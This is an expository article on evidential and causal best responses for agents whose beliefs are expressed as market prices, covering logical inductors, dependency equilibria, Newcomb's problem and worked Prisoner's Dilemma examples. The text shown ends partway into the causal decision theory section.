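# Evidential Best Responses: How Beliefs Expressed as Market Prices Determine the Best Action

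## Market prices as beliefs, and the choice an agent makes from them

In game theory, a best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected utility (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability), given what the player believes the others will do. This definition doesn't specify whether those beliefs should depend on the player's own action, which can be evidence about what the others will do. For example, someone playing against a near-copy of herself has reason to expect that both will make the same move. An evidential best response is an action with the highest expected utility when the player evaluates each action using a forecast of the others' behaviour conditional on taking that action. A causal best response is an action with the highest expected utility when the player uses the same forecast for every action.

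Two 2018 posts, *Two Notions of Best Response* and *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, apply this distinction to agents whose beliefs are expressed as market prices. Following them requires some understanding of how a price can represent a belief, what keeps such prices accurate, and how an agent uses a table of prices to choose an action.

### From prices to probabilities

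A share pays $1 if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false. To someone who gives the sentence a probability of 0.7, the share is worth 70 cents on average, so they have reason to buy it at 60 cents and sell it at 80. The only price at which they have no reason to trade is 70 cents, so a price at which someone will both buy and sell amounts to a probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a price as both a degree of belief and "a stance with respect to which bets are desirable or not".

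Prediction markets also link a trader's beliefs to his best action. Many pay traders by a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast earns the most on average. A trader in such a market who cares only about the current round does best to move the price to his own probability estimate, whatever the price was before, as *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) explains.

Some sets of prices let a customer make a guaranteed profit at the expense of whoever offers them. Suppose a bookmaker offers 60 cents for a share in "it will rain tomorrow" and 60 cents for a share in "it will not". A customer can sell him one of each, collect $1.20, and pay back exactly $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a package of bets a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea to support probability theory by showing that prices that allow no Dutch book must obey the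 laws of probability. Prices that obey those laws are called coherent.

No real reasoner can be fully coherent. If the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. The laws of probability require a sentence to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, and can't be unsure of anything else that calculation would settle.

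That is a serious limitation when the players are programs. An agent that can read its opponent's source code has all the information it needs to work out the opponent's move, but it may lack the time. The same is true of its own next move, which is the output of a computation it has not finished. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, treats "the opponent cooperates" as the kind of sentence an agent should be able to price before a proof is available.

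### Logical inductors

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weakened coherence to a condition that a computer can satisfy. In their setting, a slow deductive process, such as a theorem prover, adds to a list of proved sentences every day. The reasoner also posts daily prices between 0 and 1 on the sentences of a formal language, and must buy or sell at those prices. It trades with programs called traders, which use the price history up to and including the current day to issue buy and sell orders.

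Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the sentence is proved, the trader could in principle lose everything it has spent. After that, each share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. More generally, the trader's holdings can be valued each day under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above.

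A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits, meaning no trader whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process and gave an algorithm for constructing one. Roughly, for any single trader, one can find prices at which that trader buys and sells nothing. The algorithm combines traders into one, including more of them each day, and sets prices that leave the combined trader almost nothing to gain.

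For this to work, a trader's orders have to change continuously as prices change. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Buyers profit if the price is below 50 cents, and sellers profit otherwise. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there is no price at which it does neither, whereas a trader that shifts gradually must pass through such a price. An agent that consults prices to choose its actions creates similar sentences about itself, because the truth of "I will cooperate" then depends on prices, possibly including the price of that sentence.

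The criterion constrains prices only in the long run. If a logical inductor's prices were all set to zero on the 23rd day, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because finitely many bad days can't give anyone unlimited profit. The bounds on how long the guarantees take to hold are poor, and Garrabrant and colleagues called the whole account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theory of best responses relies mainly on two of those guarantees.

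One property of the market prices is coherence in the limit. The price of any fixed sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high forever. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. But in a repeated game the sentence changes every round, from "both players cooperate in round 1" to "both players cooperate in round 2" and so on. The agent can only use the price of the round-n sentence on day n, before the result is known. These prices need not converge, and they shouldn't if the other players keep changing their behaviour.

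A further theorem concerns lists of sentences of which exactly one must be true. If a program can quickly write out one such list for each round, the sum of the day-n prices on the nth list tends to 1. The prices on the outcomes of a game therefore approach the set of genuine probability distributions, though they need not approach any particular distribution.

The other guarantee is calibration, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies in the long run. Suppose an inductor prices the sentences in some sequence at about 80 cents infinitely often. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee, because a forecaster whose 80 per cent predictions have come true too rarely could improve that record by quoting 80 per cent for things it is certain are true.

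Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no efficient rule for picking out days from the prices can find a lasting bias in one direction. Such a rule gives each day a weight between 0 and 1, computed continuously from the price history, and the weights must add up to infinity. For example, the weight could be 0 when the price of the day's sentence is at most 0.50, 1 when it is above 0.51, and in between when the price is in between. The weighted average gap between price and truth keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, and if it converges, it converges to zero.

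The convergence condition is needed because the average gap can be large even when the prices are right. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different unpredictable digit of π decides each cluster. Fifty cents is the right price for each sentence, but after a billion true ones in a row it looks far too low. The average gap always tends to zero if the weighting picks out days far enough apart that an efficient program can find out how the earlier sentences turned out before the next price is due. A repeated game meets this requirement when each round's result comes in before the next round opens.

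In a game, calibration means that across the rounds in which the price of "both cooperate" was near 0.42, both players cooperated about 42 per cent of the time in the long run. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* depends on this property. Its proof divides the space of possible prices into small cells and compares the prices in each cell with how often each outcome occurred while prices were in that cell. The cells have blurred edges because traders' actions must vary continuously with prices.

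### A game from one agent's side

The agent is player 1, and all the other players can be treated as a single opponent, "everyone else", with one move for each combination of their actions. For example, three other players with two actions each give this opponent eight moves. If the agent's actions are rows and the opponent's moves are columns, each cell is one joint outcome of the game. The utility matrix gives each outcome's value to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the price matrix, which has the same shape, gives each outcome's current price. The same prices also form a price point, a single point in a space with one dimension per outcome, which makes it easier to see how far apart two sets of beliefs are.

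The Prisoner's Dilemma makes a convenient example. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the agent faces a program built much like itself, and that on some day the prices are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | utility 0.8, price 0.42 | utility 0, price 0.08 |
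| **Agent defects** | utility 1, price 0.12 | utility 0.2, price 0.36 |

The four prices add up to 0.98. Exactly one of the outcomes will happen, so a trader can buy one share of each for 98 cents and be certain of a dollar. If a gap this large kept recurring forever, some trader could make unlimited profit from it, and the prices would not be those of a logical inductor. But the gap can occur on any particular day, because the inductor's prices may not yet reflect that the four sentences exclude one another, and the criterion allows any error that earns traders only a limited amount.

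The row mass is the sum of the prices in a row, which is 0.50 for cooperating and 0.48 for defecting. When prices are coherent, the row mass is the probability that the agent takes that row's action. At finite times the two can differ, because the sentence "the agent cooperates" has its own price, which might be 0.52 today.

Dividing the prices in a row by the row mass turns them into a forecast of the other player, conditional on the agent's action. If the agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. If the agent defects, the figure is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. Weighting the utilities by these probabilities gives each action's conditional expected utility:

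- cooperate: (0.42 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0) / 0.50 = 0.672
- defect: (0.12 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.2) / 0.48 = 0.40

The missing two cents don't change the result if every price is too low by the same proportion, because the division cancels the error. So the calculation makes sense even for prices that are not quite probabilities, as *Two Notions of Best Response* points out in reference to logical inductors. An uneven error does change the result. For example, if both missing cents belong to the outcome in which the agent defects and the other cooperates, the value of defecting rises from 0.40 to about 0.42.

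### Expectations from prices

The row calculation assumes that the agent can look up its utility in a table. A logical inductor doesn't need the table, because it treats utility as an unknown quantity, perhaps the output of a long computation, and calculates its expected value from the prices of sentences about that quantity.

Garrabrant and colleagues calculated the expectation of the utility U, which lies between 0 and 1, as the average price of the sentences "U > 0", "U > 1/k", "U > 2/k" and so on up to "U > (k − 1)/k", where k is the number of evenly spaced thresholds. The formula is based on the fact that the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve of its probability of exceeding x, as x runs from 0 to 1. An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1. The more obvious method, pricing every narrow range U might fall in and adding up, can give a total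 above 1, because an inductor that has not yet learned that U has only one value may put high prices on several ranges at once.

To make the expectation conditional on an action a, replace each price by a ratio:

E(U | a) = (1/k) × the sum, over i = 0, 1, …, k − 1, of min( P("a and U > i/k") / P("a"), 1 )

The cap at 1 is there because an immature inductor can also price a conjunction above one of its parts. Garrabrant and colleagues gave the example of an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences, and on day 17 prices their conjunction at 0.12 and one of the two alone at 0.01. Without the cap, the conditional probability of the other sentence given that one would be 1,200 per cent.

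Ten thresholds are enough to apply the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Suppose for now that the prices of these compound sentences agree with the matrix. If the agent cooperates, its utility is 0.8 or 0, so it exceeds each of the eight thresholds from 0 to 0.7 exactly when the other player cooperates. Those eight ratios are each 0.84 and the other two are 0, so the formula gives 8 × 0.84 / 10 = 0.672. If the agent defects, its utility is at least 0.2, so the ratios for the thresholds 0 and 0.1 are both 1. The other eight are each 0.25, so the formula gives (2 + 8 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.40. Both results match the row calculation exactly.

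On a real day they would match only roughly. If "the agent cooperates" were priced at 0.52 instead of 0.50, the value of cooperating would be about 0.65. Over time, the inductor learns which outcomes put the utility above which thresholds, so the price of "the agent cooperates and U > 0.5" approaches the price of mutual cooperation. The price of the action approaches its row mass in the same way, and the thresholds get finer because k is usually set to the day number. The formula therefore converges on the row calculation, as long as the price of the action stays well above zero. Near zero, an error of one cent in the denominator can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

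Traders can bet on these conditional quantities directly. A conditional contract is a bet that lapses, with no gain or loss to either side, if its condition turns out false. Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) that traders can build one from ordinary shares. To bet that the other player cooperates on condition that the agent does, a trader can buy one share of "both cooperate" for 42 cents and sell 0.84 shares of "the agent cooperates" at 50 cents per share, which also comes to 42 cents. (This assumes that the action's price equals its row mass.) If the agent defects, all the shares are worthless and nobody owes anything. If the agent cooperates, the trade is a bet at odds of 0.84, in which the trader gains 16 cents if the other player also cooperates and loses 84 cents if not.

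### Choosing an action

A logical inductor prices sentences but doesn't make decisions. The simplest way to get a decision from one is to add a decision rule. The agent that Garrabrant described computes its expected utility conditional on each of its two available actions, then takes the action for which it is higher. This kind of agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. In other designs, the market itself makes the choice. For example, the boundedly rational inductive agent, which *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) discusses alongside logical induction, lets the highest-bidding trader make each decision.

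Many game theorists would call that a mistake, because they count an action as a best response only if no alternative does better against the same behaviour by the other players. By that standard, defecting is the best response in both columns. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly randomised, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

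Both sides can accept every number in the price matrix and still disagree about how to read it. Adding up the columns instead of dividing along the rows, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives a single forecast that the other player cooperates with a probability of about 0.55. Under that forecast, cooperating is worth 0.44 and defecting 0.64, which reverses the earlier ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* traces the disagreement to the meaning of a probability "on the supposition that the agent chooses" a given action, which evidential and causal decision theory interpret differently. The agent will take only one of its actions, and any contract conditional on the other will lapse, so the question is which probabilities it should use to value an action it might not take.

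## The evidential view: judge each action by its own conditional probabilities

On the evidential view, the agent should value each action by the prices in that action's own row, even if it will probably not take the action. Write u(a) for action a's row of utilities, p(a) for its row of prices and m(a) for its row mass. The conditional expected utility is then the dot product of the two rows (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the row mass:

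EU(a) = u(a) · p(a) / m(a)

When every action has a positive row mass, an action *a* is an evidential best response if no other action has a higher EU. *Two Notions of Best Response* gives this definition and adds a separate rule for actions with probability zero. If several actions tie for the highest EU, they are all best responses.

No price outside row a affects EU(a), and rescaling the whole row doesn't change it either. The ranking of actions therefore depends on the forecast in each row, not on how likely the agent thinks it is to take each action.

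### The Prisoner's Dilemma with numbers

Game theorists often give the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The move away from a scale of 0 to 1 is harmless, because stretching or shifting all of a player's utilities together leaves the ranking of its actions unchanged. Suppose the market is fairly confident that the players will match:

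| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | utility 2, price 0.4 | utility 0, price 0.1 |
| **Agent defects** | utility 3, price 0.1 | utility 1, price 0.4 |

Both row masses are 0.5, so the values are:

- cooperate: (0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 1.6
- defect: (0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.4

Cooperating is the evidential best response, although defecting pays one unit more in each column.

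Let q_C be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q_D the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2q_C and defecting is worth 1 + 2q_D, so cooperating is better exactly when q_C exceeds q_D by more than one half. Here the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With price rows of (0.35, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.35), the gap would be only 0.4 and the two values would swap, making defecting better. If the other player's behaviour were independent of the agent's, the gap would be zero and even an evidential agent would defect.

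The agent's expectations about its own action do not affect the comparison. Suppose the market probability of cooperation is only 1 per cent, with price rows of (0.008, 0.002) and (0.198, 0.792). The conditional forecasts are still 0.8 and 0.2, so the values are still 1.6 and 1.4. The agent's best response is therefore to cooperate, even though it is almost certain that it will defect.

*Two Notions of Best Response* briefly summarises the properties of the two definitions. Its stated reason for including the evidential one is that it will help in analysing logical inductors in repeated games, and it doesn't argue that a rational agent should choose this way. An agent built to compare conditional expectations will take evidential best responses whether or not that is wise, so anyone who wants to predict its behaviour needs the definition.

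A companion post, *logical inductor lemmas*, extends the definition from single price points to regions with blurred edges, which is useful when prices never settle on one point. An action counts as a best response in the region if it is an evidential best response at one or more points the region covers.

### Correlation without influence

Other writers defend the rule, or at least the beliefs that make it differ from the causal one. In a standard one-shot game, no player's choice can affect another's, and game theorists usually conclude that each player should also treat the others' choices as statistically independent of her own. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus argue that this doesn't follow. They rely on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that two things can be correlated either because one causes the other or because they share a cause. So players can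 believe that their choices are correlated without believing that either choice influences the other.

A causal theorist can reply that causal models usually treat a decision as an intervention, meaning that someone sets the variable from outside the model, which cuts it off from its usual causes. If a choice has no causes within the model, it can't share a cause with anyone else's choice, and the correlation disappears.

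Spohn and his co-authors reply that decision theory itself explains a choice by the agent's beliefs and desires, so the choice does have a cause. Spohn had already identified the cause of an action with the agent's subjective state in an earlier paper. Players' states of mind have plenty of time to affect one another before the game starts. In the original story of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two criminals have committed many crimes together, and they still remember what they learned about each other when the police put them in separate cells.

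Spohn and colleagues turned this into a model. Each player has a set of possible mental set-ups, and a fixed "rational law" determines which action follows from each. A joint probability distribution describes how likely different set-ups are to occur together. Correlated set-ups then produce correlated actions, even though the actions don't cause one another. In correlated equilibrium, the usual account of correlated play, each player instead sees a private signal and then freely chooses how to respond.

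Economists have described this kind of reasoning as magical thinking, a mistaken belief that one's own choice will make the opponent choose the same. The argument works well against this common criticism, because on the common-cause account a player can expect her opponent to match her without believing that her choice causes the match. Such expectations needn't be unusual, since people predict each other all the time and do better than chance.

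It is less effective against causal decision theory. Many causal theorists accept that an action can be correlated with something it doesn't influence, but deny that the correlation should affect the choice. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. You can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Taking only the closed box is the evidential best response if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Causal theorists take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed. In a 2020 survey of 1,071 philosophers that Spohn and colleagues cite, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31 per cent towards taking one.

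So getting from correlated beliefs to evidential choice requires a further premise. Spohn and colleagues take it from decision theory, where the general rule is to maximise conditional expected utility whenever the state of the world depends on the act. A causal theorist would count only causal dependence. Spohn and colleagues don't take sides on this, and hope their causal account will make the theory acceptable to both causal and evidential theorists.

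That hope seems optimistic, because in their account the information about the other player comes from the mental set-up and not from the action. A player who already knows her own set-up learns nothing more about her opponent by acting on it. Spohn and colleagues anticipate part of this worry and answer that the joint distribution can describe an outside observer's view, and that a player's awareness of her own state is not information in the ordinary sense. That still doesn't explain why she should choose by the observer's probabilities. The difficulty is smaller for an agent that reads its beliefs off a market. Its own action has a price between 0 and 1 because the agent hasn't finished the computation that will determine the action, so it is in something like an observer's position towards itself.

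### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues designed an agent that is uncertain about itself. A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and revises their probabilities after each observation. The "embedded" agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. Each hypothesis therefore predicts the agent's next action as well as its next observation, and the agent revises its probabilities after both.

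An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected reward when the agent forecasts the result of each action by conditioning on that action. The forecast includes any effects the action has within each universe, which a causal theorist would count too. It also uses the action as evidence about which universe the agent is in, because the action is more likely in some universes than in others.

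A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose the agent thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, both players run a program that cooperates nine times out of ten, and in the other, both run a program that cooperates one time out of ten. In each universe, the players make their random choices independently, so neither choice affects the other.

Before considering its own action, the agent gives the other player a 0.5 chance of cooperating. Conditional on the agent's own cooperation, the probability of the cooperative universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same calculation conditional on defection gives 0.18. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so the embedded best response is to cooperate. The two probabilities differ only because each action is evidence about which universe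 the agent is in. An agent following the causal rule would not update on that evidence and would use 0.5 for both actions, which makes cooperating worth 1 and defecting worth 2.

These beliefs can also be written as a price matrix, with 0.41 on each outcome where the players match and 0.09 on each outcome where they don't. The agent's forecast of its own action doesn't affect which action is the best response, just as the row mass didn't affect the ranking earlier. But Meulemans and colleagues require every action to have a positive probability after every history, because otherwise some conditional forecasts would be undefined.

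They call the link between the players functional similarity. They say it can arise because agents have a common origin, as when several AI systems are copies of one base model, or because agents separately reach the same solution to a problem. The extreme case is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent has proof that its opponent is an exact copy of itself. Then q_C is 1 and q_D is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

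They measure the similarity by the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, which is how much learning one would reveal about the other. In the example with two universes it is one bit, because knowing the agent's program tells you which of two equally likely programs the other player has. If the agent instead considered all four pairings of programs equally likely, the mutual information would be zero. Its own action would then reveal nothing about the other player's program, so it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues proved more generally that an embedded agent whose beliefs about itself and its environment are independent chooses exactly as a standard Bayesian agent would.

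They give two reasons for using the evidential rule. It allows cooperation in cases where the causal rule rules it out. It also suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and offer no easy way to represent an intervention. The first reason won't persuade a causal theorist, who will point out that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. The second is an engineering reason, but it applies equally to a logical inductor. Dividing one market price by another gives a conditional probability, but the market has no separate price for what would happen if someone set the agent's action from outside.

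They make a stronger case for the correlated beliefs themselves. A universe containing two copies of one program takes less information to describe than a universe containing two unrelated programs, so an agent whose prior favours short descriptions will always expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings. They also prove that an agent with such beliefs predicts at least as well on average as one that treats itself and its environment as independent. This average is taken over the agent's own prior, so the result doesn't guarantee good predictions for an agent that wrongly takes strangers for near-copies. Even excellent forecasts don't by themselves give an agent a reason to choose actions by their conditional probabilities.

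### When every player responds this way

So far, only one player has been choosing. If all players follow the evidential rule and share one joint distribution over outcomes, that distribution has to be consistent with the choices it leads to. The matrix with rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4) is inconsistent because it gives defection a probability of one half, but a player who believed it would find cooperating better and would never defect.

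A dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution that passes the test for every player. When every action has positive probability, the condition is that for each player i and any two of that player's actions a and b,

EU_i(a) ≥ EU_i(b)

where each value uses the forecast conditional on its own action. Since the condition also has to hold with a and b exchanged, all of a player's actions must be worth the same. Every action is then an evidential best response, so the players have no reason to depart from the stated probabilities. A Nash equilibrium in which every action has positive probability meets the condition too, because independence makes the conditional forecasts identical.

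Spohn (2007) introduced the concept to readers of *Philosophy of Science* in *Dependency Equilibria*, aiming to rationalise cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He wrote that he had had the idea 24 years earlier and put it aside. The longer treatment with Radzvilas and Rothfus, which contains the general results below, is a manuscript marked as submitted to *Theoretical Economics* and apparently hasn't been published in a journal.

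Others reached similar ideas by different routes. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a post from the same research community as the work on logical inductors, derives cooperation from a player's belief that the other player is similar. Its author asked readers whether the concept already existed. In 2015, the economists al-Nowaihi and Dhami proposed a "consistent evidential equilibrium" and treated evidential reasoning as a mental shortcut that people use under uncertainty. According to Spohn and colleagues, this equilibrium coincides with dependency equilibrium when there are two players. With three or more, the two differ because in al-Nowaihi and Dhami's version a player forecasts each of the others separately. A price matrix with one column for every combination of the others' actions doesn't have that limitation.

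The Prisoner's Dilemma has a whole family of symmetric dependency equilibria. Let each player cooperate with probability x. The two actions are worth the same only if q_C is exactly one half above q_D. Symmetry also requires "the agent cooperates and the other defects" to be as likely as the reverse, so x(1 − q_C) = (1 − x)q_D. Solving these equations gives q_C = (1 + x)/2 and q_D = x/2, and the joint probabilities are:

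| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| **Agent defects** | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

The first row adds up to x and the second to 1 − x, as they should. The values are:

- cooperate: 2 × (1 + x)/2 = 1 + x
- defect: 3 × x/2 + 1 × (2 − x)/2 = 1 + x

At x = 0.5, for example, each matching outcome has probability 0.375, each mismatch has probability 0.125, and both actions are worth 1.5. As x falls to 0, the family approaches mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium. As x rises to 1, it approaches mutual cooperation, which is worth 2 to each player. Defection has probability zero at x = 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies only under a more general definition that also gives a value to actions with probability zero.

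There is also an asymmetric family, in which one player cooperates with probability r and the other with probability 1 − r, for r between 1/3 and 2/3. Both of the first player's actions are worth 3(1 − r), and both of the second's are worth 3r. At r = 2/3, the first player, who is more likely to cooperate, expects 1, and the second expects 2.

### How good and how bad an equilibrium can be

A player's security level is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In this game it is 1, the least she can get by defecting. Spohn and colleagues proved that no player expects less than her security level in a dependency equilibrium. The action that guarantees this level has an expected payoff at least that high, whatever she believes the others will do, and in equilibrium no action has a higher expected payoff than the player's overall expected payoff. The likelier cooperator therefore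 expects at least 1. Individual outcomes can still fall below the security level, as when a cooperator meets a defector and gets 0.

Their other main result is that if a single outcome gives every player at least as much as some dependency equilibrium does, then that outcome, taken with certainty, is also a dependency equilibrium.

The equilibrium at x = 0.5, worth 1.5 to each player, shows why. A new matrix can put 99 per cent of its weight on mutual cooperation and 1 per cent on the old matrix. All the probability in the defection row still comes from the old matrix, so the forecast in that row is unchanged and defecting is still worth 1.5. The cooperation row is now almost entirely mutual cooperation, so cooperating is worth almost 2. As the old matrix's weight shrinks to zero, mutual cooperation becomes certain in the limit, and neither player has a reason to switch to defecting. The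 same construction works in any game, because each outcome lies in only one of a player's rows, and adding weight to it doesn't change the forecasts in the other rows.

Spohn and colleagues consider this significant because the Prisoner's Dilemma is usually used to illustrate a conflict between individual rationality and the common good. An outcome is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for everyone. They prove that any such outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every player as some other dependency equilibrium, so players who maximise conditional expected utility can reach it. But this shows only that some set of beliefs would support the outcome. Mutual cooperation lasts because each player believes that if they defect, there is a good chance the other will too, and players who never defect don't find out whether they are right.

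The ultimatum game shows how much the result allows. One player proposes a division of four dollars, either 3 to 1 in his own favour or 2 each, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. In experiments, proposers often offer roughly equal shares, although the only Nash equilibrium of this version is the unequal offer followed by acceptance. The equal division is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer thinks she would reject an unequal offer at least a third of the time, since that offer would then be worth no more than two dollars to him on average. The theory therefore permits a fair offer from a proposer who has no taste for fairness. It doesn't predict that offer, though, because every division is a dependency equilibrium in a fuller version with many possible divisions, as Spohn and colleagues note.

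Bad equilibria multiply as well. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Their interests are identical, and it is hard to see why they would choose anything but High. Now suppose both are sure that they will mismatch:

| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses High** | 0 | x |
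| **Agent chooses Low** | 1 − x | 0 |

If the agent chooses High, it expects the other player to choose Low, and if it chooses Low, it expects the other player to choose High. Both actions are therefore worth 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and the same is true for the other player. Since neither player expects more from switching actions, each of these distributions is a dependency equilibrium, even though both players want the same outcome and get 0. The security level in this game is also 0, so the lower bound doesn't exclude any of these equilibria.

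Counting equations shows that this problem is general. A two-player game with two actions each has four joint probabilities, which must add up to 1. Each player's two actions must also be worth the same, which brings the total to three equations. That normally leaves a curve of equilibria, like the symmetric family in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With three actions each, there are nine probabilities and five equations, so the equilibria can form a four-dimensional set. By contrast, a typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria.

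Mathematicians have begun to study these sets in their own right. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) covers games with two players who each have two actions, where multiplying out the row masses turns the equal-value conditions into polynomial equations. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a way to bridge the gap in dimension between Nash and dependency equilibria, using a graph that specifies which players' actions may depend on each other.

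One could instead add a rule that players choose an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for everyone. This rule would select High for both players in Hi-Lo, and mutual cooperation among the symmetric equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Spohn and colleagues mention such a rule but leave the choice between equilibria open, and admit that the problem looks more pressing for dependency equilibria than for Nash equilibria. The evidential rule doesn't settle this choice because it takes the players' beliefs as given, so even two Hi-Lo players who are certain of a mismatch are giving evidential best responses.

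## The causal view: hold the other players' probabilities fixed

On the causal view, an agent makes one forecast of everyone else's behaviour and uses it to value all of its actions. Write q for this forecast, a list of probabilities with one entry for each column of the game. Action a is a causal best response if, for every other action b,

u(a) · q ≥ u(b) · q

*Two Notions of Best Response* gives this definition and equates it with standard game-theoretic reasoning. For an agent with a price matrix, q is the list of the matrix's column totals, rescaled if necessary so that they add up to 1.

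In the Prisoner's Dilemma with price rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), both column totals are 0.5. The causal values are:

- cooperate: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1
- defect: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

The evidential values for the same prices were 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. No change in the prices would make cooperating a causal best response. If the other player cooperates with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 1 + 2r, which is always one unit more.

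In most games, the causal best response depends on the forecast. In Hi-Lo, for example, each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 otherwise. If the other player chooses High with probability r, the expected payoff is 2r for High and 1 − r for Low. So High is best when r is at least 1/3, and Low is best when r is at most 1/3.

Each of these best-response regions is an unbroken interval. In larger games the regions have more dimensions, but they are still convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. To see why, suppose that a is a causal best response at two forecasts, q₁ and q₂, and let b be any other action. Then:

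u(a) · q₁ ≥ u(b) · q₁

u(a) · q₂ ≥ u(b) · q₂

Pick a weight t between 0 and 1. Multiplying the first line by t and the second by 1 − t keeps both true, because neither number is negative. Adding the results gives:

u(a) · (t q₁ + (1 − t) q₂) ≥ u(b) · (t q₁ + (1 − t) q₂)

The expression in brackets is a mixture of the two forecasts, and b could have been any action, so a is a best response at every mixture. The same is true of whole price matrices, because the column totals of a mixture are a mixture of the column totals. So if one action is best under both forecasts, a causal agent doesn't need to decide how much to trust each. An evidential agent may still need to, because it divides by row masses that may differ between the two matrices.

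### The case for a fixed forecast

Suppose a friend could see what the other prisoner had chosen. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to defect, and it seems odd to cooperate just because she isn't there. Defecting dominates cooperating, meaning it does at least as well whatever the other player does, and better in at least one case.

A dominance argument is good only if the choice makes no difference to the facts that determine the payoff, a condition Price (2011) sets out in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He ignores the effect of studying on whether he passes. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets Price's condition because the players have no contact.

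Causal theorists see a correlation between the players as like the correlation between two tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will land heads too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, by the philosopher David Lewis, treats the Prisoners' Dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In each, one action is evidence of a good state of affairs that it doesn't cause. Lewis later accused evidential theory of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

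To turn this into a formula, causal theorists needed a replacement for the conditional probability of a state given an act. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested the probability of a conditional: if I did this, that state would hold. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the idea. The utility of an act A is then

U(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(if A were done, S would hold) × u(A, S)

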